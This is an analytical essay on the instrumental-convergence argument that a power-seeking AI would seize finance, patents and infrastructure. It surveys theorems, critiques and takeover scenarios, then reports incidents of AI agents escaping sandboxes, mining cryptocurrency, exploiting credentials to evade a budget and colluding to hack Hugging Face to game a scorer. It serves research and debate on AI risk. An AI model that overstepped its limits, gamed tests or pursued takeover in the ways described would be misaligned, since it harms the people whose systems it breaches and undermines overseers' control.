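# The argument that a power-seeking AI would quickly gain control of finance, patents and infrastructure

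## What the argument claims and where it came from

In the study of risks from advanced AI, some people argue that a power-seeking AI would quickly gain control of finance, patents and infrastructure. They claim that an advanced system with almost any goal would have a reason to gather money, technology and physical facilities, that it could get them and would do so quickly, and that one such system could come to dominate everyone else. In this literature, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one wants, and power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power that a system's designers or owners did not intend it to have. Computer scientists and philosophers worked out most of the reasoning between 2007 and 2014, and its outline has changed little since.

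The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Most goals make resources worth having, so an AI system has a reason to acquire them almost regardless of what it is for.
2. An AI system could in fact obtain money, inventions, information and infrastructure, even though people, companies and states already hold most of them.
3. It would obtain them quickly, before others could respond.
4. One system would end up dominant, with no rival able to check it.

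Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. A system might have strong reasons to acquire money but no way to hold any. It might earn money only as fast as a well-run company does. Or it might grow very fast while five rivals grow just as fast, which would lead to a multipolar outcome, where several AI systems or their owners hold power and none can subdue the rest. The argument also assumes that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers or users do not want it to.

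The claim about goals depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, illustrate the difference with drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Someone who knew nothing about where the cars were going could still predict traffic at the petrol station. The prediction about AI works the same way. Even if nobody knows what an advanced system ultimately pursues, people can still make a fair guess about what it will need along the way.

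### From the chess robot to the convergence thesis

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted online in 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would model and improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

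Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play better, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal gives no weight to the people who would lose them.

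Omohundro argued that a machine would reason consistently because inconsistent preferences waste resources and leave it open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and anyone who notices can take its money. A system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws before an adversary found them. If it removed them all, it would behave like the rational agent of economics, which assigns a value to every outcome and picks the action with the highest average value, given the probabilities.

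Omohundro brought finance into a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He pointed out that the chess robot needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It would therefore try to get more of both, and breaking into computers or robbing banks would serve those subgoals as well as honest work would. He listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others hold, and spying and better sensors as ways to get information. Such systems would have reason to act quickly, because resources acquired early are available for longer and the first to reach them can keep others out. He also expected the same systems to develop new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. He did not think the bad results inevitable, and he recommended building systems with cooperative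 goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, much as societies do with human sociopaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual name and its most careful wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that there are some things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The wording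 leaves room for exceptions, since it speaks of many agents and of what is likely. (Later researchers proved theorems of roughly this shape about idealised agents.)

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing is a convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because failing to file causes trouble that gets in the way of most other plans.

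Bostrom's 2012 paper argues that a machine could have uses for very large amounts of resources, because mature technology can turn basic matter and energy into almost anything useful, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. He therefore rejected the idea that a machine might stop at a modest amount because it lacks the concern for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth well beyond their needs. He added that gathering more may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't acquire resources easily, or for one that competes with others of similar power. His statement that a very wide range of goals would lead to *unlimited* acquisition is about a superintelligence that already has no serious rivals, so that version of the claim assumes the dominance that the argument reaches only in its last step.

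### The abilities an AI would need, and the lead they might give it

An AI with a reason to acquire resources would also need the ability to do so. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them with their uses. The right-hand column below shows the kind of resource each would mainly bring in.

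| Superpower | What an AI would use it for | Resource it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | None directly; it strengthens the other five |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | All of them, and above all keeping them |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, escaping control | Human labour, influence, information |
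| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping control | Computing power, money, infrastructure, information |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance, space transport | Inventions |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on its plans | Money, and whatever money buys |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that beat the best hedge fund would not yet have a superpower in economic productivity. He does not think an AI has to start with all six superpowers. One that was very strong at AI research, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked. In his takeover scenario, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The system takes over most of that work, gains whatever abilities it was missing,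 and then prepares in secret before acting openly.

An AI that gained this control might have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chose to. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States had such a lead in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it might have, if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities and keep bombing. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. If the United States did have such a lead, it did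 not try to use it to take control of the world, so a lead of this kind need not end in world control.

The other term is singleton, which means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required that the agency be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An AI, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton, and a singleton may contain many independent parties with their own goals. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

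Some people accept the earlier claims but not this one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does not assume a very fast rise in AI capabilities or a single winner. Carlsmith worries that humans as a whole could lose power, whether to one system or to many. He notes that chimpanzees do not benefit from the fact that no single person or institution rules the world today.

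### What there is to gain, and what it means to control it

Carlsmith also gives the most concrete inventory of what a power-seeking system might try to gain:

- Compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run. A system could buy, rent, steal or manufacture it, and with more of it could run more copies of itself or train new systems. Manufacturing is the slow route, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars.
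- Money, through investment, theft, the sale of goods and services, or influence over wealthy people.
- Automated infrastructure such as factories, laboratories, vehicles and electrical grids. Carlsmith expects an AI to find these easier to control than facilities that depend on human workers, and he expects more of them to exist by the time such systems do.
- Human labour, which a system could obtain by paying, promising, persuading or threatening.
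- Social influence, from lobbying and political persuasion to steering scientific research towards inventions that the system could use.

He lists developing new technology as another route to power, which may require laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. He drew up the list partly to show how many obstacles there are between seeking large-scale power and getting it. He adds that a well-designed system would also have uses for power, but that its goals could specify which ways of getting it are acceptable.

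Discussions of all these resources shift between three meanings of "control". Owning a resource means having a claim to it that courts will enforce. Operating it means being able to make it do things, as an engineer with the right password can do with a data centre that belongs to shareholders. Denying it means being able to stop others from using it, which may require neither legal title nor technical skill. Anyone who can cut the power line can deny the data centre to both its owners and its engineers. Similarly, a company owns its bank balance, the finance officer who makes payments operates it, and a court that can freeze the account can deny it.

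The difference matters because each kind of control has its own requirements. A thief who takes over computers operates them without owning them, and keeps them only until the owners notice and act. A patent works almost entirely by denial, because it gives its holder the right to stop others from using an invention. Omohundro's point about getting to resources first is also largely about denying them to others.

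Carlsmith gives a small experimental example of denial. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to seize the ramps and lock them in place. They had no obvious use for the ramps, but the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' barricades.

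### The argument in its current form

The best-known recent statement of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its large online supplement. They apply instrumental convergence to a newly built superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans generally. They expect current methods to produce systems with strange final goals that researchers can neither predict nor shape well. They think such a system would be dangerous out of indifference rather than malice, because it would care about many odd things and happy, free human beings would not be the best means to any of them.

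From there they conclude that, whatever its goals were, the system would try to survive, improve itself, push technology to its physical limits and gather resources on the largest possible scale. It would prefer plans that leave few relevant decisions to anyone else, so it would build its own infrastructure. The authors imagine it first hiring people who don't know about each other for small, separate tasks, and continuing until it has supply chains and factories that humans could not shut down. It would hide all this until interference no longer mattered.

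In their account, speed and dominance are mainly things the system would prefer. A plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years, so the system would choose the quicker plan, other things being equal. It would also want to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible. Because humans might build a competitor at any time, it might have to act before it was ready. These motives give it reasons to hurry and to shut out rivals, but how fast it could move and whether it could shut them out depend on factories, markets and opponents.

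Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the proposal that the world should build several superintelligences and let them balance one another. They argue that superintelligences that had agreed on how to divide the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. On this view, the group would have the same reason as a lone system to stop anyone else from building another, and humans would be excluded in either case.

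## Why different goals would lead to the same pursuit of resources

The argument starts from the claim that an AI system with almost any final goal would have a reason to gather resources. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this claim with examples and informal reasoning. Researchers have since tried to prove it mathematically, and philosophers have examined how much the proofs establish. Few of them doubt that resources would help a system reach its goals, but they disagree about whether the system would therefore take resources and how far it would go to get them.

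### A choice between a dead end and a hub

Suppose an agent can go left into a dead end and stay there forever, or go right to a hub and choose one of three rooms to stay in instead. It cares only about where it ends up, and nobody knows which of the four places it likes best.

There are 24 ways to rank the four places. The dead end comes top in 6 of them, and one of the three rooms comes top in the other 18. If all the rankings are equally likely, the agent will head for the hub three times out of four, even though it values the hub only as a way to reach the rooms.

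If the dead end stands for being switched off, this is the chess robot's reason for staying on. If the hub stands for having money, this is also a reason to get money, because money can lead to many different things. But the example strongly favours the argument, because it assumes that the agent gives up nothing by going to the hub, that nobody tries to stop it, and that every ranking is equally likely. Most objections to the argument deny one of these assumptions.

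### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives general versions of this result. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard way of modelling an agent in machine learning, which list the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 0 the agent cares about almost nothing beyond the next step, and with γ near 1 it is very patient.

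The paper treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's ability to achieve one particular goal from a state *s* is the most reward it could collect by starting there, written V\*(s). Power is roughly the average of this over many reward functions R:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each reward in the toy case is a random number between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. A hub with *n* rooms has a power of n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before. The power is 0.9 with nine rooms and 0.99 with 99.

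These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn, so Turner and his co-authors used symmetry to get a result that doesn't. If a reward function makes the dead end the best place, swapping the dead end's reward with that of one particular room makes the hub the better choice. So every reward function that favours the dead end has a partner that favours the hub. They compare this to a vote among all the reward functions made by reshuffling the same set of numbers, and prove that a state can't lose this vote to another if its options include a copy of everything the other state offers.

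"Most goals" therefore means here that, within any set of reshuffled reward functions, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. This is not a claim about the goals that engineers are likely to give a system. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshufflings may be much more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

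The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Researchers often model being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave, and most reward functions make avoiding that state optimal for such an agent. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring. The result depends on the agent caring about long-run reward. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare the reward in the shutdown state with the reward in the hub that leads to other states, and either would be equally likely to be higher.

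The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. It also says that it is not yet formally understood when seeking power disempowers others. In one of its examples, agents more often choose the option with less power. An agent can go to a state from which it can reach three end states, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three, but more directly. The first state gives it more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But in two cases out of three, the agent's favourite end state is one of the two it can reach more directly, so going through the first state would be a detour. Acquiring money could similarly be a detour for a system that can reach its goal without it.

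*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the environment consists of separate regions and an agent decides at each step how to divide its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the allocation yields. An agent that cares about only one region loses nothing by stripping the others of resources, provided that it gains more than it uses. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's rules. For example, nobody in the model owns the other regions or offers to trade.

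Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then removed the assumption that the agent is optimal, which matters because real systems rarely are. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the tendency to seek power remains as long as the decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. In the toy case, a confused agent that always heads for the place it ranks *lowest* also goes to the hub in 18 of the 24 rankings, because each of the four places is as likely to be ranked lowest as highest. An agent that went left whatever its ranking would not be retargetable and would show no such tendency. According to Turner, useful AI training processes are often retargetable, and the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

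This makes the theorems much more relevant to real AI systems, but they still concern the share of possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Systems that learn from rewards add another complication. Developers use the reward function to shape the system, but the system may come to pursue something else. The set of goals it could learn may be very different from the set of reward functions in the proof.

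### From finding power useful to taking it

Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the usefulness of certain things to the likelihood that agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes that step apart and separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
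- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and some power, few do it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument about AI depends on the claim that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

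The informal case starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. There are many small examples of failure. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. Later, in environments full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will happen and that some will go unnoticed. But a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humans, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad thinks that the existing examples fall far short of this, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

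Thorstad also doubts that an advanced system would take its instructions as literally as these systems did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This evidence shows what the model knows, but the worry is about what a system would do. Turner answers a similar objection in his dissertation by pointing out that an AI could understand what people wanted and still search for plans that serve a different objective. Thorstad's test does count against the old picture of a highly intelligent machine that understands language poorly, but it gives us much less information about how a system would act if it had tools, a long task and something to gain.

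His objections to the theorems are harder to answer. He points out that a result about avoiding shutdown mostly concerns a later stage of the argument. It would help explain why people couldn't just switch off an AI that was already set on disempowering humanity, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would set out to disempower anyone. Turner and his co-authors define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want power in that sense in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

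He then proposes adding Dreamland, a large set of states that an agent can move among freely but never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If ten such states replace the dead end in the toy case, there are thirteen end states, and the agent's favourite is in Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen. If the theorems predict behaviour, engineers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states doesn't determine what it will do, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown is also weaker.

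The ten states are indeed much the same, and this weakens the theorems somewhat, because counting options means little until someone specifies which differences between them the agent cares about. A defender of the theorems could argue that the world outside Dreamland contains many more differences that matter for a typical goal. That seems generally plausible to me, but it is an assumption about goals, and counting options was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

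Thorstad's last objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down needn't have come close to resisting, even if most reshufflings of the values it assigns to outcomes would make it resist. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, but it isn't luck that keeps them from being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reshufflings that favour a crime, without making a crime more likely. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent system with imperfect training could likewise learn that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity.

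Whether that comparison holds for AI depends on how reliably training instils the values that developers intend. Thorstad supports his optimism with examples rather than measurements. Turner predicted in 2022 that most *possible* formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Both could be right, because Thorstad is asking which objectives an AI is likely to have.

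In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of his paper "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis on agents whose basic desires are picked at random. He finds some convergent goals but, as Tarsney reports, doesn't think that power-seeking is one of them. An agent with random desires may tend to favour choices that keep its options open. But according to Thorstad's account of the paper, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close options off, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a tendency to preserve options from a tendency to make them as secure as possible, and only something like the second would push an agent to remove everyone who might one day interfere.

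Gallow also warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and with no downside, then power is useful to everyone by definition, and nothing interesting follows. The money, patents and power stations in the argument about AI do have downsides, because an agent has to earn, take or defend them, and each of those can go wrong. Gallow concludes more broadly, and Thorstad agrees, that nobody can show that agents would seek power in a troubling sense without substantial assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

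### How much the thesis can predict

Tarsney, writing partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the thesis. He models agents that maximise the average value of the outcome in decision trees where some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. He assumes as little as possible about their goals. He favours no outcome in advance, rules out no assignment of values, and supposes that the agent is not indifferent between everything. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

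If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If that position extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least some small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's reach this way because they improve its chances at whatever it tries to do, though he admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation. Survival and free information also add options while keeping the old ones, since an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing, and one that learns something can always ignore it.

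Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which can make it impossible to tell which position has more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of every kind of random agent. His proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, as in the toy case, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The table shows how much each ability is worth to two kinds of agent.

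| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Nobody can predict which ability an unknown agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals. For example, nobody could predict whether an AI with unknown goals would keep a secure position or gamble on a larger one.

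The problem largely disappears when absolute power is attainable. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts much more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power, and where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they may want, such as a quiet life. As with Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition, the reason to gather resources is strongest for a system with dominance already within reach.

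Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would give way to anyone who suggested something else. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses by it. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense. He also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it, so the possibility of such a dislike may not change the overall tendency to seek power. But it changes a great deal if developers can reliably train agents to have that dislike.

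Arepo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader complaint. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept may be too murky to have made any meaningful predictions about the real world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo thinks that, on the most charitable reading, the concept's predictions are much worse than those a good general model of AI behaviour should make. Arepo also places the thesis among sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, which have a poor record, and wants a more grounded framework to replace it. Arepo describes the post's generalisations about the field as a non-expert's educated guesses.

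The charge of vagueness is fair to much of the informal literature. Claims about "a wide range of goals" or "many intelligent agents" are compatible with almost any result, and a system that ignored an easy chance to gain resources would not clearly refute them. The charge is less fair to the formal work. Turner and Tarsney both define exactly what they mean by "power" and "most goals", and their theorems are correct for the agents they describe. But those theorems apply to agents with randomly chosen goals, which no company is trying to build.

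So people who rely on the thesis also need evidence that training will leave advanced systems with goals that make it worthwhile to acquire resources on a large scale, and with too little concern for the people in the way. The sceptics have shown that the proofs fall short, but not that AI systems will be safe. If developers can't control what goals a system ends up with, and it has a real prospect of near-absolute power, most of the reasons for expecting restraint no longer apply. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

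### When an attempt is worth the risk

A system that would benefit from more power still has to consider what happens if it tries to gain it and fails. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, their choice about whether to seek power becomes much more complicated.

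Carlsmith took this up again in a 2025 essay on when people should worry about AI power-seeking. He set out conditions that a system must meet before it would seek power in the way that these scenarios require. It has to plan coherently, for example, and to understand the world well enough to recognise what power could do for it. Its incentives matter as well, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a system values success at S, failure at F, and the best result it can get without seeking power at B. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worthwhile if

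p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

which means that *p* has to be greater than (B − F) / (S − F). Set success at 1 and failure at 0. A system that can get 0.9 by cooperating should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. One that can expect only 0.05, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, should try at anything above 5 per cent. A system could therefore have good reason to make an attempt that will probably fail, if it has little to lose.

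Risk also reduces the share of goals that favour trying to reach the hub in the toy case. Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that an agent which fails to reach the hub gets nothing. The share of goals that favour trying is then three quarters of the chance of success. With a two-in-three chance it is half, and with a one-in-three chance it is a quarter. Even if the hub led to unlimited rooms, the share could not exceed the chance of success. Under these assumptions, anything that makes an attempt more likely to fail, such as good monitoring or strong rivals, reduces the share of goals that favour making one.

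Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, where a plan is very likely to succeed if the system tries it, from the "non-easy" kind. He argues that people should worry about takeover even from systems that fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, agrees but thinks that most scenarios still assume too much good judgement. In them, a system seeks power because it has at least a plausible chance of success. Taylor expects that badly judged attempts could come earlier.

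Taylor starts from the uneven abilities of AI models. They can be excellent at narrow tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hacking, and poor at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. Taylor also thinks that a model could come to seek power regardless of whether it is useful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, might produce this tendency, or the model might take on the character of someone who seeks power. Such a model could carry out dangerous actions successfully as part of a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor illustrates this with three scenarios and concludes that developers should put more effort into "option control", which means limiting what a model can do rather than shaping its goals.

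Scenarios can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. But if Taylor is right, sceptics can't assume that a system won't seek power just because doing so would be irrational. Believers also can't treat every grab for resources as confirmation of instrumental convergence, since a model might make one out of habit or imitation. Such an attempt could also do serious damage even if the system didn't end up in control of anything.

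## Whether current AI agents seek resources nobody gave them

The theorems can't show which goals training gives to real systems, so this section looks at how those systems behave. AI agents are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line. Researchers have recorded several cases of agents using computing power or access that nobody had given them. They have also built tests to measure how often agents take such resources when they are within reach.

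In each case it matters whether the resource served the agent's task, whether agents with different goals sought it, and whether the agent kept it afterwards. Someone who takes a colleague's laptop without asking, uses it to finish a presentation and puts it back has broken a rule but hasn't accumulated anything. Such task-bound acquisition stops when the task is done. Open-ended acquisition means gathering more than any current task needs and keeping it for later. The argument about finance, patents and infrastructure depends on open-ended acquisition, or on a task so large that the difference hardly matters.

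### Mined cryptocurrency and free model calls

The best-known case is ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) describes how the team built ROME on Qwen3, an existing language model. ROME is fairly small, but the team presents it as a rival to larger models with over 100 billion parameters (the usual measure of size).

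During reinforcement learning, ROME practised tasks in sandboxes, closed environments that should keep an agent's actions away from other computers. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

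No prompt had asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks didn't require it. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use, which is puzzling because a side effect isn't a means to anything. Cryptocurrency would not have helped ROME pass the tests for its programming tasks, and nobody has said what other purpose mining might have served. The team's account doesn't include a transcript of the agent's reasoning, the amount mined or who could have spent it. The agent may have sought money for some purpose. It may also have repeated a pattern from its training data, which included terminal sessions from developer forums, or stumbled on mining while trying out commands.

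ROME's case looks the most like open-ended acquisition, but it also has the least evidence about motive. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the agent "went rogue and started a side hustle", which implies that it had a plan. The team's account doesn't document one. After the incident, the team tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training by hiding security hazards in ordinary tasks and training the model on examples that avoided them.

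In *RSIGym* (2026), a research agent running on Anthropic's Opus 5 model had a fixed budget for its experiments. Soon after starting, it found the credentials for its own model, which the researchers paid for separately. It wrote scripts that used these credentials to make calls and checked its balance before and after each one. The balance didn't change. The agent had made 15 successful calls, worth about six cents, when a monitoring agent raised the alarm and the researchers stopped the run. It was evidently looking for a way around its budget, since it was checking whether the calls were free. But it had not yet submitted any work, so nobody knows what it would have done with the extra calls.

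### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

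Soon after the incident, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the aim was to get hidden answers to the test. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test and treats them as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

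The agents' behavior can be read both as pursuit of a test score and as what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since they gained access to another company's systems as a means to that score. But this is only limited evidence for convergence, because the agents were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, even though their tasks differed. Their activity also declined as many of their runs ended, so nobody can tell whether they would have kept the access. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others, which doesn't fit the view that each agent was pursuing its own score.

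The impossible tasks may be the most instructive. An agent with a modest goal normally stops once it reaches that goal, but these agents could not reach theirs by honest means, and many kept trying. A persistent enough agent can therefore acquire a lot without authorisation even if its goal is limited.

Headlines called the system "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this was wrong because the agent had done what it was asked, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

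The argument about power-seeking doesn't depend on malice, as Omohundro's chess robot shows, so the lack of any sign of malice in the record doesn't weaken it. Woodward's other point, that people had set the task, is more important. The incident shows agents using forbidden means to pursue a goal they had been given, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they have final goals that their designers don't want.

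METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Such a deployment would presumably run on computing power that nobody had assigned to it. The conclusion does not claim that any agents actually started one.

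The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and find out how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would settle most of what remains unclear about ROME.

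### What models write in invented scenarios

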